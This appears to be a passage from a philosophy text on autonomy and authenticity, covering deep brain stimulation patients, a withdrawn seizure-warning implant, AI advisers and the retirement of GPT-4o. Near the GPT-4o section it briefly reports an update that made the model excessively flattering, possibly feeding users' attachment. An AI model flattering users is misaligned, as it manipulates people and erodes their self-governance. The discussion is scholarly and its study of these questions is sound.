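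The algorithm adds a judgement about which of the patient's states need correcting. A device for depression that treats low mood as adverse might increase the current at her father's funeral, when she would want to be sad. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients with OCD. They thought the problem would be especially hard to handle if a patient didn't recognise that her mental state was harming her.

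A third kind of device detects unwanted activity and lets patients decide whether to start or increase the stimulation. This seems to give them more autonomy, but Zawadzki imagines the Dutch patient using one. Because mania can be euphoric, he might turn the current up, enjoy the result and want more. He could also switch the device off before each appointment to hide his symptoms from his doctors.

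### The argument from authenticity

The bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote in 1998 that it would be worrying if an antidepressant changed his personality, even for the better, because the new personality wouldn't be his. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the US President's Council on Bioethics added that such drugs act on a passive person, who feels their effects without understanding them as he would understand the effects of practice or experience. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

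1. A person lives authentically only if her traits and choices express her true self.
2. A treatment that changes her traits directly gives her traits that don't come from her true self.
3. So the choices she makes because of those traits don't express her true self.
4. Living inauthentically is a loss, even for someone who becomes happier or more capable.
5. So there is a reason against such treatment, which its benefits may outweigh but do not remove.

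Elliott and the Council focused mainly on enhancement, the use of medicine to improve healthy people. Both stimulation patients were ill, but Mr. B's love of Cash's music played no part in curing him, so it is a good test of the second premise.

People who favour enhancement often appeal to authenticity too. *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) quotes Elliott's later observation that people describe everything from Prozac to face-lifts as "tools of self-discovery and self-fulfilment". They accept the first premise but reject the second, because they think the treatment removed something that was hiding their true selves.

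Others reject the fourth premise. James Hughes, writing about medication for attention disorders, says the real question is whether a drug makes people happier and better able to achieve their goals. But achieving a goal may be worth less to someone if the goal doesn't express her own character.

### A self to discover or a self to create

On one conception of authenticity, each person has a self that exists before she makes any choices about it, and she lives authentically by discovering it and being faithful to it. On the other, she creates herself by choosing which traits and projects to take up. The bioethicist Erik Parens linked the first to gratitude for what we have been given and the second to creativity, and thought that most people are drawn to both.

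David DeGrazia defends self-creation. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) reports his view that a project of changing oneself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if a person chooses it because she prefers it, she identifies with that preference, and her identification doesn't result mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Such a project can include drugs or brain stimulation. Whether the patients' new selves count as authentic therefore depends on which of the two conceptions is used.

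| | A self to discover | A self to create |
|---|---|---|
| The Dutch patient | He is himself when clear-headed, and he chose to live as someone else | He chose stimulation authentically, though what he does while manic may not be authentic |
| Mr. B | His taste of forty years is his own, and the current produced the other one | His love of Cash is his own if he embraces it knowing where it came from |

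Mr. B seems to meet the condition in the last cell, since he was pleased with the result and remarked that Johnny Cash's music seemed to go with the stimulation.

The verdict in the first column is less secure for Mr. B than it looks. His OCD began when he was about 13, and people usually form their musical tastes in late adolescence and early adulthood, so his old favourites were the tastes of someone who was already ill. A defender of self-discovery could argue that the illness had hidden a bolder man for 46 years and that the stimulation revealed him. Mr. B goes back to the Rolling Stones when the battery runs down, which shows what he likes without stimulation but not which of his tastes is the true one.

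The self-creation view has a problem that resembles the regress in Frankfurt's theory. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope point out that when someone is struggling to work out which desires are really hers, telling her that the ones she endorses after careful reflection will be authentic does little to help, because she wants to know which self should do the reflecting.

Neil Levy thinks the two conceptions are compatible in moderate forms. People have talents and dispositions that suit them to some lives better than others, although nobody has a fixed essence. They can also remake themselves, though only partly and with difficulty. Self-discovery may even require drastic change if someone finds that her way of life doesn't suit her.

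### Why the Dutch patient chose the ward

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon treats the Dutch patient's decision as a matter of autonomy. While he was competent, the man judged that a life of being unable to move would be worse than a life of being manic. Someone else could reasonably have chosen the opposite. Sigmund Freud, for example, had painful mouth cancer for many years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end so that he could think clearly.

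Glannon is troubled that the Dutch patient's autonomous decision took away his ability to make any more. The decision resembles an advance directive, in which a person with early dementia says how doctors should treat her later. But the Dutch patient lost his competence at once, and his doctors could restore it by turning off the current. Glannon concludes that they should offer to do this from time to time and ask him again. If he refused these reviews while competent, they should respect that as well.

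Zawadzki discusses writers who compare the Dutch patient to Ulysses, who also accepted a restriction to get what mattered most to him. But Ulysses was soon free again, while the patient made one autonomous decision that took away his autonomy in nearly all later ones.

In *Authenticity or autonomy?*, Kraemer (2013) sees a conflict between autonomy, meaning mental competence, and authenticity, meaning the experience of feeling like oneself. On this reading, the man gave up his competence in order to feel like himself.

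Kraemer's earlier article shows why such feelings deserve attention through two patients with Parkinson's disease from a study by Schüpbach and colleagues. A 48-year-old accountant said he had been asleep for years and would now take his life in hand. A 38-year-old journalist could move much better but felt like a machine and had lost her passion. Both treatments succeeded medically, but only the accountant felt he had found himself.

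Nobody knows how common either experience is. Zawadzki reports that 66% of Schüpbach's 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. In *Becoming more oneself?*, no OCD patient felt alienated by the device, and one compared it to a new hip that she could forget about. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 works on the ethics of the treatment and found that 65 were literature reviews or opinion pieces and only ten were interview studies.

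Glannon explains the Dutch case better. The man's wish to get out of bed is enough to account for his choice, whichever state felt more like him. Richter calls the disagreement somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony. Even if the man did say he felt most himself while manic, mania often makes people feel grand and invulnerable, so the feeling would be poor evidence.

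The conflict also depends on equating autonomy with competence. In Christman's theory, being autonomous partly means acting on motives that belong to one's authentic self, so authenticity is part of autonomy and can't conflict with it. A competent person, who understands her options and can weigh them, could still fall short of autonomy because her motives are not her own.

### Values that last

Pugh and colleagues try to say which motives those are. They identify the true self with a person's values and rational beliefs, so far as these fit together and persist. Her values can change, but she must be able to make sense of each change in terms of other values she keeps while it happens. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts show the miser Scrooge that he will die alone and despised. This persuades him to be generous because he already cared about avoiding that fate. Pugh and colleagues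 compare this kind of change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others.

They then distinguish traits from values. After stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a 70-year-old man had sexual urges that he didn't want and couldn't control. The urges were inauthentic, but he could still decide whether relief from his symptoms was worth having them. A patient whom stimulation makes apathetic may be less able to make such a decision. If she says she doesn't mind being apathetic, her doctors should give her answer less weight, because the stimulation has affected the standards she uses to judge the treatment.

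On this view, Mr. B's new taste is a trait, and it is harmless as long as he doesn't object to it. If he likes Cash because he is no longer anxious, the change also fits what he wanted from the operation. The Dutch patient's choice has authority because he made it when the current was not influencing his values. If he demanded while manic that his doctors never turn it off again, his demand would have much less authority.

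The view is least helpful when someone has two sets of values, both coherent and long-standing. Pugh and colleagues admit that she can't easily choose between them, because anything she appeals to will belong to one set or the other. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest assuming that her authentic values are the ones other people widely regard as reasonable. Pugh and colleagues reply that this lets other people decide who she is, and could allow doctors to impose what they think best in the name of her true self.

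*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) illustrates this as a practical problem through a fictional patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she turns down a demanding operation that might prolong her life. When it is off, she feels able to cope and wants the operation. She is legally competent in both states.

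Meier and D'Sa propose asking such a patient for her choice both with the stimulator on and with it off, and describe five ways to proceed if the answers differ. Doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, her latest choice, or her earliest one. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider. Or they could redesign the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states. Showing her the reasons fits best with Pugh and colleagues' view, because it lets her look for values she holds in both states. But she still has to read those reasons with the stimulator either on or off, so she cannot decide from a neutral position.

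Meier and D'Sa don't assume that the real Ruth is the one without stimulation, because a device can become part of someone's identity over time. Some people with seizure-warning implants came to feel that the implant was part of them. A closed-loop device would make it even harder to compare Ruth with and without stimulation. Its current changes from hour to hour, so there is no single "on" state in which to ask her.

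### Effort, origin and character in decisions with AI

The authenticity objection also applies to some decisions that people make with AI. In a hypothetical case, Tomas hates conflict and has always let his brother decide how to care for their father. His brother now wants to sell their father's house. Tomas mentions this to an AI assistant, which suggests that he object and drafts a firm, kind letter. He reads it, agrees with every word and sends it two minutes later. The decision took him almost no effort, the idea came from a machine, and nobody who knows him would have expected it.

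The lack of effort doesn't make the decision any less his. An honest woman who finds a wallet may return it without being tempted to keep it, and her honesty is as much her own as that of someone who has to struggle. Effort is often good evidence of how much a person cares, because people seldom work hard for things that don't matter to them. Tomas's brother would be misreading the evidence if he inferred from the polished letter that Tomas had agonised over it all weekend, but Tomas may care about the house as much as if he had.

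Credit is different, because it depends on what someone was trying to achieve. Someone who takes a taxi to the finish line of a marathon hasn't run it. If Tomas wanted to protect his father's home, the letter does that, and he deserves credit for sending it but little for its wording. If he wanted to learn to stand up to his brother, he has hardly begun. Losing the need for effort can also be a loss in itself. The journalist in Schüpbach's study said that before the operation she had fought every day to be like everybody else, and that without the fight her life was empty. Her decisions were still hers, but the treatment had removed the struggle that gave her a purpose.

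The origin of a motive matters less than the objection implies. Mr. B found Johnny Cash because a radio station played a record, and most people's motives begin by similar accidents. Tomas can ask whether the assistant's suggestion fits things he already cared about, such as his father's wish to stay at home. He needs this check because sincere approval isn't enough when the assistant has also shaped his standards, as happened to Owen.

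Because the letter is out of character, Tomas has reason to reread it before he sends it, but not to think that the decision belongs to someone else. His habit of giving way may never have reflected his values, in which case the letter expresses them better than his silence did. An assistant that had learned to imitate his past letters would probably have drafted another letter that politely gave way. Similarly, a music service that relied on Mr. B's forty years of listening would have kept playing him the Rolling Stones. Software that treats a person's past behaviour as his true self can make it harder for him to change.

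### How advice differs from current

The comparison with stimulation fails in an important way, because the assistant gave Tomas a reason he could assess and the current gave Mr. B none. Tomas could ask whether his father really wanted to stay in his house, and whether that justified a quarrel. Pugh and colleagues draw the same contrast between talking therapy and treatments that act directly on the brain. Patients are more likely to understand a change that comes from therapy, because they themselves decided to think differently. The Council's complaint about passive subjects therefore applies much better to stimulation than to an argument.

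Yet words can influence a person without persuading him through reasons. Praise, a confident tone or a well-timed message may affect Tomas much as a change of mood would. And stimulation can work through a person's reasoning. Meier and D'Sa note that patients often can't separate its effects from their own thinking, and fit both into one coherent story. When the current is on, Ruth weighs the same facts about her operation but finds the risks less acceptable.

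People can examine advice more easily than electrical stimulation as they receive it, but the effects of advice can be harder to reverse. Doctors can switch off a stimulator, wait up to a few hours for most of its effects to fade, and ask the patient again, although scarring and some slower changes in the brain remain. Closing an assistant doesn't remove the beliefs a person formed while using it. To make a comparison like Ruth's, Tomas has to write down what he would do about the house, and why, before he asks the assistant.

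## A seizure-warning implant and the company that controlled it

The Dutch patient's doctors could switch off his stimulator and ask him what he wanted. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, wanted to keep her brain implant but lost it permanently because the company that made it ran out of money. The problem lay in her position in relation to other people, the subject of relational theories of autonomy, rather than in her own thinking.

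### How the implant warned of seizures

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, designed the implant to warn people when a seizure was likely. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports the first trial in humans, in which surgeons in Melbourne operated on 15 people whose seizures had not responded to drugs. The journalist Christine Kenneally (2021), in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, describes Leggett's operation in November 2010, when she was 49. A surgeon laid electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a device in her chest. The device sent the signals to a hand-held unit that she was supposed to keep with her at all times.

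*Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) explains how NeuroVista trained the software. At first the unit only recorded brain signals, and the company compared the recordings with the times of the patient's seizures. From 288 features of the signals, such as their average strength at one electrode, its computers selected the 16 that best distinguished the period before a seizure from ordinary periods in that patient. The company then loaded the resulting algorithm onto the patient's unit, which showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a blue light when it was unlikely and a white light in between.

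A light that was always red would catch every seizure but be useless, so NeuroVista compared each algorithm with random warnings that kept the light red for the same share of the time. In a hypothetical example, if the light is red for 25 hours in every 100, random warnings catch about 25% of seizures. An algorithm that catches 75% with the same number of red hours does 50 percentage points better than chance. To pass, the red light had to beat chance and catch more than 65% of seizures.

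The algorithm passed for 11 patients, and 10 of them reached the assessment four months later. In two patients, every seizure came while the light was red, but each had only three seizures in that period. The blue light was reliable enough to use in only five patients, though no seizure came while it was on in four of them. The average warning was 114 minutes, with a range from 5 minutes to 16 hours.

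The implant warned of seizures but did not act on the brain. When its light turned red, Leggett took medication, and the seizures didn't come. The neurologist Philipp Kellmeyer contrasts a device that decides alone when to give an electric shock with one that shows a traffic light and leaves the patient in charge of the response. He allows that some people may prefer the automatic device because it doesn't keep reminding them that they are ill.

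However, she had little way of checking the light. If it turned red and she took a pill and had no seizure, the pill might have prevented one or the warning might have been false. In one fortnight, another patient had six red lights and two seizures. Memory was no more reliable. Patients' own diaries listed from about one-seventeenth to more than 13 times as many seizures as the implant recorded, so the company knew more about their seizures than they did.

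### Six people with the same device

In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of them started doing things he had avoided, such as playing cricket. Another patient ignored the signals and carried on as before.

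Patient 6 said of the device that "it became me". With it she could bake and shower safely, and make plans without worrying about what might happen. Her words match those of Leggett, who told Kenneally that she had never before had a self she could trust.

Patient 3 had coped for years by pretending that her epilepsy didn't exist. The implant's constant beeping and red light made her feel ill all the time and not in control of what she was going to do, and she became depressed. Her story closely resembles that of Hannah Galvin, a former dancer who joined the trial at 22. In Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*, Galvin recalls that her device went off almost constantly. It was working correctly. According to Kenneally, it was predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither Galvin nor her doctors had known about.

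On a reasons-responsiveness theory, accurate information should help a person govern herself, but a warning gives her a reason to act only if she can do something about it. Leggett could take a pill and go to bed, but Galvin could hardly do that a hundred times a day. Galvin's feeling that she had lost control may therefore have accurately described her life with the device.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, contrasts the two women to argue against a simple version of the extended mind thesis. Both implants were close to the brain, interacted with it continuously and played a large part in the wearer's thinking, but only Leggett came to regard hers as part of herself. Cassinadri concludes that a device that extends someone's thinking extends her self only if she also accepts it and can judge whether it serves her aims.

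Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that a person's account of how an implant feels may not be accurate. They treat Patient 6's remark that nothing could stop her as a sign that she may have overestimated her abilities. Leggett first spoke to Gilbert in 2015, two years after she lost the device, so grief may also have affected her memory of having it.

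### The removal

NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then could not find more investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. If the battery ran down, a wire broke or the wound became infected, the company would no longer exist to help. The software would probably have deteriorated too, since DiLorenzo and colleagues report that many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months.

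According to a report by Jessica Hamzelou excerpted in jmason.ie's *A brain implant changed her life* (2024), Leggett was the last person in the trial to give up her implant, and she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it. Tubig and Gilbert (2023) explain in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* that the offer failed partly because nobody could have adjusted the settings or replaced the batteries.

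Surgeons need a patient's consent to take out an implant, so Leggett could formally have refused. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, argue that refusing was not a real option because it would have left her with an unsupported device in her head. Her consent still does well on most tests of autonomy, since she understood the operation and responded to a good reason for having it. These tests assess how someone chose among her options, but Leggett was troubled by how few she had.

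Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one patient from the trial for six years and reported lasting trauma after the implant was removed. They write that the removal "robbed" her of capacities she had gained through the implant, which implies that the capacities were hers to keep. A critic could answer that they were only lent to her for the trial, and that the removal returned her to where she started.

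Tubig and Gilbert's interview with a paralysed man provides evidence about the critic's view. They spoke to him before he was due to lose an implant that let him move his arm. He had always known he would not have it forever. He said that if he had believed it was permanent, losing it would have been almost as traumatic as his original spinal injury. Being told in advance may make the loss easier to bear, but a person who has organised her life around an ability still loses more than if she had never had it.

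Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that Leggett's seizures returned after the operation. By the time Kenneally met her in 2020, she had learned to recognise a "flip-floppy" feeling that came before them. When she is unsure, she asks her husband, who tells her to go with her first instinct, and she usually takes a pill. Kenneally describes her as seizure-free, but she would still like another implant.

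### Relations as causes and relations as conditions

Leggett's story fits the causal view of relational autonomy well, because other people changed her capacity to govern herself. The trial team gave her a device that helped her plan, her husband supports her judgement, and part of what she learned outlasted the implant. On this view, the company improved her autonomy for three years and then damaged it by closing.

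Constitutive theorists count such relations as part of autonomy itself, so they can deny that a person is autonomous even when she endorses the way she lives. Marina Oshana describes a woman who was a doctor before the Taliban came to power and has since embraced the subservient life they prescribe for women. The woman has thought about it carefully and is content, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because other people control how she lives and could punish her if she changed her mind. The woman would count as autonomous under Frankfurt's test, and might under Christman's.

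The two views disagree about Leggett's happy years with the implant. A causal theorist sees nothing missing from them. Someone who follows Oshana would ask whether Leggett already lacked something while the device was working, because other people had complete control over its future.

Leggett was not in the Afghan doctor's position. NeuroVista controlled one important support in her life, but not where she went or whom she saw. She met and married her husband while she had the implant, and set the hand-held unit aside when she walked down the aisle. Oshana's claim is also about how a person's life goes over time, not about single choices, so each decision Leggett made to take a pill could still have been her own.

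Catriona Mackenzie's account, published in 2014, makes it easier to describe such mixed cases, because it divides autonomy into three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it requires | Leggett with the implant | Leggett after the company closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom and opportunity to act on choices that matter | She can go out and plan her day | She cannot keep the device or pay anyone to maintain it |
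| Self-governance | The skills to make decisions that fit her values | She uses the warnings to decide what is safe | She loses the warnings and slowly learns to notice the signs herself |
| Self-authorisation | Regarding herself as entitled to direct her life, with others' recognition | She trusts herself for the first time | Nobody asks how she feels about the loss until Gilbert rings |

Mackenzie's account of self-determination is constitutive, because self-determination depends directly on laws, money and other people's power. Self-governance is a set of skills, which relationships can cause a person to develop. Galvin's case shows that one dimension of autonomy can be damaged while another stays intact. She was free to leave the house and take precautions, but the device undermined her confidence in her own view of her life.

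Other relational theorists consider the patient's relation to the device itself. In 2017, Sara Goering and colleagues applied the idea of relational agency to implants, arguing that a device may support or burden a user's ability to act, or be otherwise "intertwined with" it. Brown (2019) takes up this idea in *Modulating Agency* and objects to treating an implant as an outside force that simply gives people autonomy or takes it away. Users develop skills for living with the implant, which Brown calls an agential competence. Leggett showed such skills when she silenced the beep, found a holster that suited her and learned what to do when the light turned red.

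Brown adds that each part of an adaptive device reflects decisions by the institutions behind it. Leggett said that she and the implant had become one, but a third party had trained the implant, and that party's decisions determined how long the two would stay together.

### Power that a company has but does not use

Republican political philosophers call this kind of exposure domination. For Philip Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and she has no control over how he uses that power. Republicans therefore count even a kind master's slave as unfree. The slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has good reason to keep the master in a good mood.

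Frankfurt's cases suggest that a decision is still a person's own if something could have overridden it but didn't. Pettit can agree, because his claim is about the person's standing, not about who made the decision. Someone could choose for her own reasons all her life and still be unfree in his sense if she needed another's permission to do so.

NeuroVista had some power of this kind. It could retrain the algorithm, and the sponsor of a trial can normally decide to end it. Tubig and Gilbert point to companies' discretion to deny support to people who want to keep using an experimental implant. But domination is a poor description of how Leggett lost her implant, because a company that runs out of money and fails isn't interfering at will, even though its customers suffer.

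The difference affects what would have helped Leggett. The remedy for domination is to limit what the company may do, such as by barring it from ending support without the patient's agreement. That rule would not have worked against an insolvent company. She needed money set aside for maintenance, and someone else with the right and the knowledge to do it.

### The retirement of a chatbot

A company with plenty of money can withdraw a product too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o, and some saw it as a friend or partner. After they protested, OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. In February 2026, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

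The table compares the company's power over the component in the two cases, and what the user could do about it.

| | NeuroVista's implant | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter it? | The company, by retraining the algorithm | The company, by updating the model |
| Who can withdraw it? | The company, by ending support | The company, by ending access |
| Who can read what it records? | The company, which used the brain recordings for training | The company, which stores conversations |
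| Who profits? | The company hoped to sell the device | The company sells subscriptions |
| Can the user leave? | Only through surgery | At any time, but without the model |
| Can the user object? | She can complain, though Galvin felt that nobody took her seriously | She can protest or cancel |

GPT-4o's users were much better off in most ways than NeuroVista's patients. They needed no surgery, they could switch to other chatbots the same day, and few of them depended on the model for their physical safety. But OpenAI's decision fits Pettit's description better than NeuroVista's collapse does, because OpenAI could have kept the model running. The 2025 protest succeeded because the company chose to give in. When it withdrew the model six months later, users had no more right to it than before. A person who runs an openly available model on her own computer is not subject to this power.

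It doesn't follow that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had already reversed an update that made the model excessively flattering. The same tendency may have produced some users' attachment, much as his assistant's encouragement produced Owen's ambitions, and losing the model could have made those users more self-governing. A republican would still object that the company alone decided whether the loss was good for them. OpenAI could have retired the same model with much less arbitrary power over its users if it had been obliged to give long notice, hear objections and explain its decision.

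### Whether depending on others rules out autonomy

One objection to constitutive theories is that they seem to count too few people as autonomous. A diabetic depends on insulin makers, an employee on her employer, and a man who cannot dress himself on his carer. Any of the people or companies they depend on could withdraw. If exposure to someone else's power is incompatible with autonomy, hardly anyone is autonomous, and disabled people are the least autonomous.

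Heart pacemakers suggest an answer. Tubig and Gilbert cite Joseph Fins, who notes that any hospital with a cardiology service can support a patient with a pacemaker. Such a patient may depend on his implant more than Leggett did on hers, since his life may be at stake, but if one hospital turns him away, he can go to another. On the most plausible constitutive view, what matters is whether some particular party can leave a person without help or recourse, and many people who depend heavily on others are not in that position.

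The view implies that everyone who volunteers for the first trial of a new implant gives up some autonomy by taking part. This seems true, but it is more a reason to protect them than to keep them out.

Christman has a different worry, that a theory which calls people non-autonomous because of how they live shows too little respect for their decisions. Such a theory may also encourage others to overrule them. Kenneally describes a woman who became suicidal after doctors implanted a stimulator in a trial for depression. They wanted to remove it, but she refused because she hoped it might still help. The doctors told her that she was not competent to decide, although Gilbert, to whom she wrote long emails, found her coherent and rational. She may have been wrong about the risk, but judging that someone lacks autonomy is dangerous when the people making the judgment already have power over her.

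To avoid this, a constitutive theorist should judge a person's situation separately from her decisions. Leggett's dependence on a company's finances counts against the arrangement, but it gave nobody a reason to discount her wish to keep the implant.

### What the law covers

Legal protection has developed fastest against companies that read brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv had stored his recordings, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence. The court ordered the company to delete them.

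Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, asking governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought.

Neither the American privacy laws nor the Chilean ruling would have kept Leggett's implant working. Cassinadri and Ienca explain that the sponsor of a trial has no legal duty to maintain an implant afterwards unless the trial agreement requires it, which it usually doesn't. Under international guidelines for medical research, including the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors should plan for continued access to treatments that have helped participants. Cassinadri and Ienca want to strengthen that duty by appeal to "neurorights", proposed rights over one's own brain and mind. They argue that the removal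 violated Leggett's right to control her own mental life, whether the implant was part of her mind or only something her mind relied on.

After NeuroVista closed, no one still in touch with Leggett could honour a right of this kind. Her doctors and the researchers could not make batteries or retrain the software. Tubig and Gilbert argue that researchers should at least provide care for the effects of removal, including counselling. Leggett received none after the trial ended.

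## AI aids that add abilities a person lacked

While it worked, Leggett's implant let her do things she could not safely do before. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether an AI device could go further and make someone morally responsible for conduct that she would not be responsible for without it. They call a person a moral agent if she meets three conditions, which they adapt from the philosopher Kenneth Himma:

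1. She can make free choices.
2. She can work out what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons.
3. She is motivated and able to act on her conclusions.

The abilities that autonomy requires come in degrees, and a person may have them in some situations but not others. Telakivi and colleagues imagine three people who come to meet a condition for autonomy with the help of an AI extender, and three who stop meeting one because of the extender.

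| User | Before | Device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | Severe borderline personality disorder leaves her at the mercy of her impulses | A shirt that improves impulse control | Gains free choice |
| Riku | He often fails to notice that he has upset someone | A helmet that reads emotion in faces, movements and voices | Gains moral deliberation in social situations |
| Lisa | She is too depressed to start what she knows she should do | A "motivation pump" that tracks her mood, suggests when to act and releases mood-lifting chemicals | Gains moral motivation |
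| Reko | He runs his own busy life | An app that plans his days and drafts his messages | Loses free choice |
| Jari | He knows his own past | A memory enhancer that sometimes invents events | Loses sound deliberation |
| Sari | She does her duty but is tired of the effort | A "moral enhancer" that takes over demanding decisions | Loses moral motivation |

The devices are hypothetical, but some closely resemble real designs. In 2010, McHugh and colleagues designed a wristband for children with attention disorders that uses the child's heart rate to detect a coming outburst and suggests ways to calm down.

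Riku's case is the most convincing of the three successes. The helmet gives him facts he was missing, he already wants to respond well to other people, and he decides for himself what to do. Lisa's case is less clear because the pump changes her mood directly, as a brain stimulator can. If it gave her just as much energy for a plan she thought was wrong, it would make her more active without making her more responsive to moral reasons. Telakivi and colleagues themselves think motivation is harder to supply than self-control or the ability to recognize emotions.

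### Part of the agent or an obstacle to it

Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in how people describe these cases. When the device helps, we readily say that the person and the device together form a moral agent, but when it harms, we say that the person is a moral agent and the device is preventing her from acting as one. Mari's shirt therefore counts as part of the agent and Reko's app counts as an outside obstacle, although both people are coupled to a machine that does some of their thinking.

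They defend the asymmetry by distinguishing what makes up a thinking process from what makes up an agent. The two systems may be alike as thinking processes, but an agent is something with certain abilities, so whatever gives it those abilities is part of it. Only Mari's shirt is part of an agent, because it contributes to her ability to choose, while Reko's app does not contribute to his.

This rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because it depends on ability and not on whether the results are good. Suppose Riku used his helmet to find out when his sister was most vulnerable so he could borrow money from her. Despite this bad purpose, the helmet would still be part of how he thinks, and he would be fully to blame. If Lisa's pump made her visit her grandmother regardless of what she had decided, it would do some good but would not be part of her agency.

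Jari's case is harder for the rule. His enhancer retrieves real memories and invents false ones by the same process, so the rule seems to make it part of him when a memory is real and an obstacle when a memory is false. People don't treat the brain this way. If Jari misremembered a quarrel without any device, the false memory would still be his, and his friends would say his memory was unreliable. By the same standard, the enhancer is an unreliable part of how he remembers. Otherwise he could take credit for its accurate memories while disowning the false ones, much as a user of a speech implant might try to disown only her hurtful remarks.

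The rule also can't help decide whether a person is autonomous. To apply it, we first check whether she has the ability and then count whatever supplies it as part of her, so saying that the shirt is part of Mari adds no evidence that she chooses freely. Whether her choices now follow her own reasons is better evidence. Reko's choices don't follow his, because the app would have filled his Saturday with errands whether or not he cared about them.

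### Competence and options

Telakivi and colleagues are concerned with responsibility, but a similar argument applies to autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the need for options with a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live. The man can decide only trivial things, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz also imagined a woman on an island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her choices matter enormously, but she can think only about survival.

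Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) developed the argument from ability in *Autonomy and Enhancement*. Since philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, the three looked for something most theories share and found the ability to reason, by which they mean logical competence, understanding (including freedom from false beliefs) and critical analysis. On the hierarchical account, for example, an unwilling addict has to recognise that her desires conflict before she can do anything about it. On theories that require a coherent plan of life, she needs to understand her circumstances and compare different plans.

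They reach the same conclusion from the standard examples of lost autonomy. Brainwashing, manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness all interfere with a person's reasoning. Someone who moves to England because she loves sunshine and thinks the climate is pleasant, for example, hasn't really chosen what is best for her. If worse reasoning reduces autonomy, better reasoning should generally increase it.

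Applied to AI, the argument is that autonomy depends on abilities and options, and some AI aids improve people's reasoning or self-control or give them more options, so these aids make people more autonomous. Mari gains self-control, Riku gains understanding, and Casey Harrell's speech implant gives him back the option of having a conversation.

One objection is that better reasoning might paralyze people, because someone who sees every consideration may never decide. Schaefer and colleagues accept that some abilities could exceed an ideal level, but they doubt that most people have reached it. They also regard knowing when to stop deliberating as part of reasoning well. Pömsl objects that improving single aspects of reasoning is not the same as enhancing autonomy. For example, a person could become much better at logic and still be just as easily swayed by flattery.

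The argument is weaker for AI than for the biomedical enhancement that Schaefer and colleagues had in mind. A drug that improved someone's memory would improve her thinking, but an AI aid can improve her answers without changing her thinking. Schaefer and colleagues also say that the more directly someone engages with a problem, instead of relying on other people's views, the better her claim to have formed her ideas autonomously. That favours aids that help a person reason over aids that give her conclusions.

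### Moral advisers and Socratic assistants

Proposals for AI moral advice differ on whether the AI should recommend an option. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would start from the user's own moral principles. If she cared about animal welfare and low emissions, it would gather information she had no time to find and recommend the option that best fitted her principles. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant. It would ask the user what she meant by a word, whether the facts supported her and whether her judgements were consistent, and leave the conclusion to her.

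The first kind of adviser respects the user's values but may do little to develop them. Sari could enter her principles once and then follow its recommendations for years. A Socratic assistant would keep her practising by answering every question with another, but it would hardly appeal to her, because she bought her moral enhancer to avoid that effort.

Practice with an AI coach can help people learn a skill they want. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, on most of the qualities measured. If Riku is able to learn, he might therefore do better with a coach that taught him to read people than with a helmet that always did it for him.

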